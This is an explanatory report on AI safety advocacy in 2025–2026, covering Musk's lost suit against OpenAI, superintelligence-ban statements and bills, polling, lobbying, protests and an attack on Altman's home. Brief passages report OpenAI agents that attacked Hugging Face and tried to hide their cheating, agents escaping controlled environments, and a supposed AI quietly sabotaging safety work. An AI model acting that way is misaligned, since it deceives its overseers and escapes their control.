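Musk continued his lawsuit, and his lawyer Marc Toberoff said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. By then Musk's aims had clearly diverged from those of the safety advocates, who regarded the deal as a partial success. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and make the defendants give up billions of dollars. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts the sum at $150 billion, while The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts it at up to $134 billion.

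On 18 May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland unanimously rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours of deliberation. The nine jurors' verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and said substantial evidence supported it.

The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates, which were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for a third. Musk said he had not understood how far OpenAI had moved from its nonprofit roots until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early operations should have known much earlier. Its lawyers also argued that his donations were unconditional, but the jurors never reached that question.

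William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals. By July, that court had received an appeal from xAI's separate suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, but not one from Musk's suit.

The result shows a weakness in private lawsuits over a charity's purpose. A charity may drift from its purpose over many years, so a donor who sues early will struggle to show that anything has gone wrong, and one who waits for clear proof may miss the deadline to sue. Jennings and Bonta avoided this problem by examining a specific transaction before it closed. Their conditions also survived the verdict, since the California agreement is only between the state and OpenAI and does not depend on other cases.

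### Subpoenas and the cost of Musk's company

People who challenged OpenAI faced consequences that critics of a government department usually don't. A company being sued can subpoena outsiders for relevant documents, and in 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring.

Calvin said that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI. He said the company wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB-53, and he saw the demand as intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding Encode. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

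Kwon's explanation would justify a narrow question about Encode's funding, but it doesn't clearly explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's conversations with legislators to defend itself against Musk. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, which had not filed a brief in the case. A subpoena forces even a group with nothing to hide to hire a lawyer, search its files and worry about exposing people who spoke to it in confidence. That burden is far heavier for a nonprofit with a handful of staff than for OpenAI, and other small groups may have decided to stay out of future disputes.

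The link to Musk also damaged the critics' case in public. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the California nonprofits' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors", although those groups had made their own petition and asked for different remedies. The same letter described Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit in February 2025 as a sham. An official without time to tell the campaigns apart could easily conclude that Musk was behind them all. When Musk lost, OpenAI could also present the verdict as an answer to the wider charge that it had betrayed its mission, although the jury had not considered that charge.

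Musk's suit helped other critics somewhat by making public early emails among OpenAI's founders. In one from 2015, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Hedley and his colleagues quoted it to show OpenAI's original purpose, and they did not have to join the lawsuit to do so. With hindsight, Encode might have done better to put all its effort into persuading the attorneys general to act, though nobody could be sure in December 2024 that they would.

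### What the delay was worth

Ten months passed between OpenAI's first plan and the final restructuring. The company kept training and selling models throughout, so the delay gave safety researchers little or no extra time. The delay was valuable because OpenAI, unlike the attorneys general, had a funding deadline.

The nonprofit also ended up with a more valuable stake, worth about $130 billion in October compared with the roughly $30 billion that newspapers had reported in January. Much of the difference came from OpenAI's rising value. The reported 9–19% would have been worth about $45 billion to $95 billion at the October valuation, so the larger share added roughly $35 billion to $85 billion. But the nonprofit lost its right to all profits above the old cap, which could have been worth far more if AGI proves as lucrative as OpenAI once predicted. OpenAI has promised $25 billion for work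 on health and on technical ways of making society resilient to AI, but has not set a date for spending it.

A longer delay might have cost OpenAI part of the SoftBank money and slowed its purchases of computing power. But Google, Anthropic and xAI would have kept going, so Scott Alexander's objection to unilateral stopping would have applied. The better terms avoided that objection, so they are the stronger reason for having gone to the attorneys general.

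Legal challenges based on charity law will not work against most other frontier developers. Anthropic and xAI were set up as public benefit corporations with no charity in control, and Google and Meta are ordinary companies, so no attorney general can demand that they put humanity before their investors. OpenAI was exposed to charity law because its founders had promised in its founding documents to put humanity first. These cases give the founders of new AI companies a reason not to make that promise.

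## Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence

OpenAI's founding promise binds only OpenAI, so advocates who want every company to stop short of superintelligence need a rule that covers them all. Campaigners for a prohibition are seeking agreement on the goal first, by asking scientists, public figures and legislators to declare that nobody should build superintelligence yet. They leave the definitions and enforcement for later. By July 2026, more than 71,000 people had signed one such statement. Two months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a bill to ban superintelligence, for which they had to define superintelligence and decide how to enforce the ban.

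### A short statement and its signatories

A politician who fears superintelligence may not know how many colleagues feel the same, and may keep quiet to avoid looking like a crank. This may have been true of some members of Congress who praised Soares's book in private but would not endorse it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is meant to help such politicians by creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence, so that the first senator to speak up doesn't feel alone. Precise wording would hinder this, because every added clause gives somebody a reason not to sign.

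The institute launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want a ban on building superintelligence to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can keep it safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". They do not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or whether a poll, an election or a vote in a legislature would prove that the public agreed.

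Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories. Steve Bannon also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. So did Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

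None of the American frontier developers' chief executives signed, though some had signed a much milder statement in May 2023. That statement, from the Center for AI Safety, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no specific action. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The pause would have covered any model more powerful than GPT-4. The request drew over 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, but the companies did not comply.

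Compliance with the 2025 statement would be harder to check than compliance with the pause letter. The statement demands more because its halt has no end date. But it would let a company keep training new models as long as none was superintelligent, whereas the pause letter would have stopped the next one.

The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". But Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, thinks creating superintelligent machines is immoral and completely unnecessary. Bengio and Moore could both sign because the statement leaves open whether superintelligence should ever be built, but a legislator writing a law has to choose between their positions.

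### What the pollsters asked

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, that proponents expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks.

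The pollsters then asked how companies should develop it. About 30% of respondents said nobody ever should, and another 34% said nobody should until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Together these are the 64% reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes this as 64% agreement with the statement. That is a fair approximation, though the published options don't mention public buy-in, and respondents who said "never" want more than the statement asks for.

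Tegmark went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He presumably subtracted the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". But the pollsters counted 16% who would accept development at that speed or through normal business processes and classed another 16% as ambiguous, and few of those people had asked for a prohibition.

Respondents also rated several policies separately and could support all of them. An immediate pause until developers prove safety had 64% support, and slow, heavily regulated development had 73%. Regulating AI like ordinary software was also more popular than the pause, which suggests that many respondents approved of anything that sounded like oversight.

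In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters, mostly setting each policy against the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). This is compatible with the other survey's results, because someone who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe counts towards the 64% in that survey but may well choose safeguards over a ban in this one.

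### ControlAI and the value of a signature

ControlAI lobbies legislators individually. It says its staff have briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians and the prime minister's office since November 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed its statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 93 of them at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. That makes about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons.

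The assessment puts the conversion rate at about 48.5%, but applies that figure only to some of the politicians ControlAI met. Dividing the signatures by the roughly 160 meetings gives 78%. Neither figure includes politicians who ignored the invitation, and ControlAI relied almost entirely on approaching people it didn't know.

Even so, ControlAI's results are some of the best evidence on whether blunt warnings put legislators off. It tells legislators about extinction "without mincing words", and about half of those it counts then add their names to a public statement. Soares's anecdotes about dinners and book endorsements are much weaker evidence for candor. ControlAI's evidence is limited, though, because it combines an alarming message with an easy request.

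British signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but they do not call for a prohibition. Signing carries little risk for Labour MPs, whose own manifesto promised the regulation, or for Conservatives, who are asking a Labour government to keep its word. The German version does ask for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, but it calls on Canada to negotiate one, apparently an error from hasty adaptation.

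The objection that signing takes no effort is therefore largely right, but ControlAI can reply that signatories later do things that take more. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti) credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified. Members of several parties also backed an amendment in the Commons in March 2026. ControlAI has given the prime minister's office a full draft bill. By July it also had the Labour peer Luciana Berger leading a push to have AI formally recognised as a security threat, which is the subject of *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). All this takes work, but a parliamentary debate commits ministers to very little.

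In the United States, where Connor Leahy directs its work, ControlAI goes further and asks for a legal prohibition on superintelligence. It says it has helped Americans send their representatives over 195,000 messages supporting one. The messages add outside pressure to the private briefings, but when a tool makes writing to Congress easy, each message is a weaker sign that the sender will vote based on the issue.

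### Bills to ban superintelligence or suspend AI development

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI.

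In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals, which they liken to the existing punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill is stricter than the institute's statement, which describes how a prohibition could end. Russell and Bengio left room for a safe superintelligence, so they could reasonably refuse to support a permanent ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had called for a verifiable deal with China, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

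Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill by name, which was probably riskier for them than signing is for an MP. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

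Other American proposals either would impose a narrower suspension or have not yet become bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes most of them as they stood on 18 November.

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214 | Sanders, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Building new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards | In the Senate commerce committee since 25 March 2026 |
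| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar, Rep. Ro Khanna | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development until federal rules exist | Introduced in both houses in September 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna | Models capable of improving themselves, until federal guardrails exist | Planned |
| AI Under Control framework | Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed | Superintelligence, and AI systems that design more capable ones | A policy framework, with no bill yet |
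| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | A particular model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Before the House, with 11 co-sponsors |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu | AI systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |

A moratorium on building data centres does not need to define superintelligence, because an inspector can see whether someone is building a data centre. But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

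In the next Congress, a ban would need the votes of 11 Republican senators to override a veto by Trump, even if all 56 Democratic senators voted for it. William Lawrence, who campaigned for a pause on AI development, will join the House, but there is no sign yet that 11 Republican senators would support a ban.

### Defining what to ban

Boaz Barak complained that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and even the statement's supporters define it differently. The statement's introduction describes AI that would beat all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement uses "most".

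Sanders and Casar used a much lower threshold in an early summary, which covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That might have included products already on sale, because a chatbot can match an ordinary person at translation, programming and exam questions. The sponsors had probably noticed the problem by 23 September, when they were describing AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The new wording still leaves a court to decide which humans to compare the model with and which domains to count. A second definition, which covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, is closer to what people fear but impossible to test safely.

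The sponsors improved their wording within three weeks, which supports Tegmark's view that such details can wait. A harder problem is that regulators can measure a model's abilities only after training, and by then a superintelligent model might already be out of control. The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

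Testers can look for such abilities in weaker models, so the ban could take effect before anything superintelligent exists. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. If that counts as the ability to deceive humans, the bill would immediately forbid models that companies already have. Sanders might welcome this, but it may surprise legislators who thought they were banning only a future technology.

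Khanna wants to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without people training it. He told NBC that this was beyond current technology and that banning it "should not be controversial", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. But AI systems already help researchers build their successors, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls an early sign of the same process. Khanna's law would have to specify how much of that work people must still do, a share that companies could at least record and auditors could check.

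### MIRI's treaty, secret development and China

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. On this view, it makes no difference which country builds it, and a national ban that drives the work abroad achieves nothing, so they call for an international treaty.

One commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* thought Yudkowsky's book left the hardest part unexplained. He wanted a treaty broader than any in existence, the commenter argued, while Russia was fighting a major war in Europe and China might be preparing to invade Taiwan. The commenter would have taken the proposal more seriously if it had resembled the New START treaty on nuclear weapons or the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which had limited aims and detailed rules.

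Researchers at MIRI have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Governments would verify the limit by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. Computing power is a better basis for a treaty than a definition of superintelligence, because an inspector can measure it before training is finished. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research itself, which is much harder to detect.

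Barak also feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy. Chip tracking is the best reply for now, since training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A company would also struggle to hide the project from its own staff, some of whom already publicly support a ban. But as training becomes more efficient, a secret project could be smaller and easier to hide. A government could also protect its own project with secrecy laws, so Barak's objection is stronger for state projects than for company ones.

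Trump objects to a prohibition because of rivalry with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, and he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Khanna replies that China's leaders don't want to lose control of AI either, and that they have more to fear from it because they rule a more closed society. He wants a treaty that bans recursive self-improvement and lets inspectors monitor the leading laboratories. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium".

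Two governments that both want to remove the danger may still fail to reach a treaty, because each may suspect the other of cheating. This is why MIRI's researchers emphasize verification so heavily. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September summit to start a dialogue on AI risks, which falls far short of inspections.

The China objection applies more strongly to the Sanders-Casar bill than to a treaty. The bill would direct the American government to pursue international agreements, but American companies would have to stop before anyone had signed one. Casar acknowledged that some in industry objected to a mandatory pause on those terms, and answered that no other industry gets to choose its own level of risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address what Chinese companies would do in the meantime. The sponsors could have met the objection by making the pause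 start once China accepted a similar one, but then the bill might never take effect, and they think the danger is too close for that.

### Whether a large demand helps smaller ones

Some supporters of a ban don't expect to win one soon. They hope that calling for it will make rules requiring testing and audits look modest, and that companies will accept those rules to avoid something worse. This could also backfire if opponents start to treat every modest rule as the first step towards a ban.

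Steinhauser's reaction fits the hopeful view, because the bill let him present his own group as the measured one. The FRONTIER Act also gained support, going from six backers in early September to 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, after the ban became public. But the Hugging Face attack and an election came in the same months, and either could explain the change better. Ten House members from both parties cited AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments when they asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

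The AI Policy Institute's survey shows that required safeguards can be the popular middle option, but it can't show that the ban made them popular because it had no comparison group that never heard of a ban. A pollster could run that experiment cheaply, since about 1,400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in support for safeguards from 65% to 70%.

So far, the demand for prohibition seems to have moved other Democrats towards bans more than it has moved Republicans towards safeguards. El-Sayed built his framework on the Sanders-Casar proposal and added a ban on recursive self-improvement. Some critics hardly distinguish between prohibition and milder demands. Amodei had proposed only slowing down, but in the argument that followed, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called one strain of AI safety thinking "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age".

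Mike Johnson was the Republican leader whose view of testing and audits mattered most, because as House speaker he could decide which bills reached a vote. Six days after Sanders and Casar released their text, he said he hoped any guardrails would be "voluntary", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

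## Protest, pause groups and the effect of radical tactics

Campaigners can make other people's demands look moderate by asking for much more, as Sanders and Casar did, or by protesting in ways that others would not. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI all protest in public, but they disagree about breaking the law. Such tactics can help or hurt advocates who deal with officials, depending partly on whether people can tell the groups apart.

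### How the groups differ

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes a movement that now has local chapters around the world. Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Both want to halt frontier development until it is safe to continue. They stay within the law, organising marches and petitions and asking legislators for meetings.

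Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they started Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use civil disobedience. Stop AI also demands a permanent, international ban on developing AI, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, whereas PauseAI would let companies resume development.

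### A blockade, two hunger strikes and two marches

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that can excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the jury convicted her of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She was sentenced to jail and said she would keep organising from there.

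Stop AI made national news in November 2025, when a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. But Gazetteer SF found that the group had struggled to win support in the city even as public anger over data centres and AI's risks grew.

Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in the autumn of 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI threatens human survival and call for an end to its development. He stopped after 30 days, saying his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei had not responded. Michaël Trazzi held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office that September. He asked only that the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, promise to stop frontier development if the other major companies did too.

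Trazzi then used the same demand for a march called Stop the AI Race. On 21 March 2026 protesters walked from Anthropic's office to OpenAI's and then to xAI's, asking every chief executive to commit to a conditional pause. The organisers, Stop The AI Race (2026), wrote that Hassabis had already "taken the first step". Elmore and Soares both gave speeches. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" of protesters, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Far more people signed the superintelligence statement, though signing takes much less effort than marching.

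A second march followed on 11 July. Robin Sloan, who took part, wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would not have joined a general protest against AI, but admired the precision of this demand. The demand also avoids Scott Alexander's objection to unilateral stopping, because no company would have to stop alone. But a single refusal anywhere in the world would leave every other company free to continue, so a chief executive who expects a refusal can make the promise with little risk of having to stop.

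### Elmore's case for outside pressure

In 2023 Elmore argued that nearly all AI safety advocates were playing an inside game of persuading decision-makers directly, and were neglecting the outside game of pressing them through voters, the press, protest or the courts. She thought each approach would make the other more effective.

Her main example was the Alignment Research Center, which tested AI companies' models and had to worry that the companies would deny it access. She argued that if the public distrusted the companies enough, the companies might ask for such tests themselves to calm their critics. She also argued that demanding a pause would make other rules seem moderate and shift the burden of proof from people who fear AI to the companies building it. Campaigners would not need to draft the law, since their job was to show legislators what the public wanted.

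Elmore had seen this division of labour succeed in animal welfare, where she had worked. The Humane League asks food companies to treat animals better but also holds protests. A more radical group, Direct Action Everywhere, breaks into farms at night and films the conditions. A company that turns down the Humane League may face something worse, which gives it a reason to agree. Elmore added that animal advocates rarely worry that one group's stunts will make another lose access. The Good Food Institute could welcome Tyson Foods' investment in a start-up growing meat from cells while the Humane League was attacking Tyson online.

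The comparison has two weaknesses. A food company can buy eggs from uncaged hens without losing its business, while an AI company that pauses alone may lose to its competitors, so protesters would have to put far more pressure on it. Elmore's example also depends partly on activists who break into farms, although she expelled those who wanted to break the law in support of her own cause.

She accepted that public campaigns could make AI a partisan issue. If Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", she wrote, his opponents might start to favour faster development. But she expected AI to become political whatever advocates did, and thought a broad coalition would be harder to dismiss as belonging to one party.

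### Why many safety professionals stay away

Many more AI safety professionals sympathise with a pause than support PauseAI. In a 2025 online discussion, a computer science student asked why, and the most common answer was Shulman's argument that demanding a pause uses up too much political capital. Others thought their own work would reduce the danger whether or not AI slowed down, so they saw no reason to switch to campaigning.

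Some objected to PauseAI in particular because they thought its published proposals would restrict models that even many pessimists consider harmless, and that its list of AI's risks was indiscriminate. Looking careless about smaller claims makes it harder for an organisation to get officials to trust its warnings about extinction. One supporter of PauseAI US gave status as another reason for reluctance, admitting that writing research papers and policy reports felt prestigious, while being seen at a protest felt silly.

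Others doubted that a pause would work. One commenter shared Barak's worry about secrecy and expected military research to take the lead within about three years. Another thought that PauseAI needed a visible AI accident to win support, but that a dangerous AI would more likely sabotage safety work quietly inside a company. That objection looks weaker since the very public attack on Hugging Face.

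These are better reasons for not joining PauseAI than for disparaging it. Someone who needs an official's trust may have to avoid protests, but can still say that a pause would be the best policy if governments could agree on one. One participant thought saying so would use very little political capital, and that colleagues who dismissed the idea entirely made every other proposal look more extreme.

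Anton Leicht objects more broadly to building a popular movement at all. He told Transformer that there is a huge gap in knowledge between the small community of insiders and everyone else. He fears that a movement big enough to matter would campaign on data centres and child safety and drop extinction, while damaging the credibility of safety experts. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape what it passes. A 2025 poll by Seismic partly supports both men. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI, so a movement would have to attract people with other issues, and they would probably care more about those issues than about existential risk.

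### Research on radical flanks

A radical flank effect occurs when a more radical group raises or lowers support for moderate groups in the same cause.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement whose tactics or agenda varied. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. They also saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast and identified with it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not increase support for the moderate group.

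That last result is evidence against the idea that demanding a ban will make audits look modest. It suggests that PauseAI, which has a radical demand but lawful tactics, may do less for moderate groups than Stop AI does. But the respondents only read a short description in a survey, which is very different from following a campaign for years.

Radical groups may lose public support even when their actions help other groups. In six experiments reported in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported movements less when they used extreme actions, such as blocking roads or vandalising property. The movements included animal rights and opposition to abortion, and participants reacted this way whatever their politics. PauseAI has told prospective supporters that there is no evidence of protest backfiring unless it is violent. The experiments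 contradict that claim, but they also support PauseAI's decision to avoid disruptive protest.

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protests for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that had not taken part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more.

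A rise of 2.6 percentage points equals about 37 more supporters in a sample of that size. The study had no comparison group of Britons who had missed the protests, so other news that month could have contributed to the rise. People who were becoming more interested in the climate might also have paid more attention to both organisations.

Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied the effect of violence by comparing 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government or win independence. Armed groups fighting for the same cause did not make these campaigns more successful, and campaigns with such groups alongside them had fewer participants. Campaigns against dictatorships and occupations differ greatly from those over AI policy, but this study measured whether campaigns succeeded, while the others measured survey responses.

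The climate result probably applies only weakly to AI. Just Stop Oil was in the national news for days, while few people outside San Francisco are likely to have heard of Kaufmyn or the blockade. People cannot compare a moderate group with radicals they don't know about. Britons also knew Friends of the Earth already, but few American voters could name a moderate AI safety group that might benefit.

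The experiments also made it obvious to participants that they were reading about two separate groups, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names, some of the same former members and the same targets. It can also be unclear who belongs to Stop AI. The group said in April 2026 that it had removed Reichstadter the year before, but Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with it at the time of Kaufmyn's trial. An official who dislikes AI regulation has an incentive to treat the groups as one movement.

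### The attack of April 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home with a firebomb. Nobody was injured. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters that morning. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, he faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. He also faces state charges, including attempted murder. Prosecutors allege that he travelled to the city to kill Altman and was carrying a document that referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI.

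Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer said in July that his client had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

PauseAI condemned the attack and described its connection to the suspect in *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they considered ambiguous. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

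Opponents quickly blamed the wider movement. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Others replied that AI executives had also warned of disaster. Krishnan did not distinguish a lone suspect from the groups that had condemned the attack, which is the opposite of the contrast that Simpson and his colleagues found.

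In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, a Stop AI leader, had threatened to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and had then disappeared. Stop AI warned the major AI companies and published a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, saying that he might be a danger to himself or others.

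Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups and warned that ignoring their concerns could cause resentment. Transformer pointed out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

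PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful groups make violence less likely because frightened people would otherwise act alone. This is plausible, but this case does not support it. Moreno-Gama had found both groups, and if the charges are true, neither their rules nor the peaceful alternatives they offered stopped him. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, did not blame the safety community for the attack. But he said that arguments about such high stakes can be misread as justifying extreme action, and that advocates must therefore work continuously to prevent radicalisation.

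## How funders divided money between policy advice and public campaigning

Large funders mostly chose research over politics, which left both protest groups and lobbying groups short of money. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety work, gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers. PauseAI US, a protest group with a staff of three, planned to spend about $440,000 in 2026. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that had met congressional staff more than 400 times, shut down most of its work in June 2025.

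### What American charity law allows

Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose any candidate. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but its donors get no deduction.

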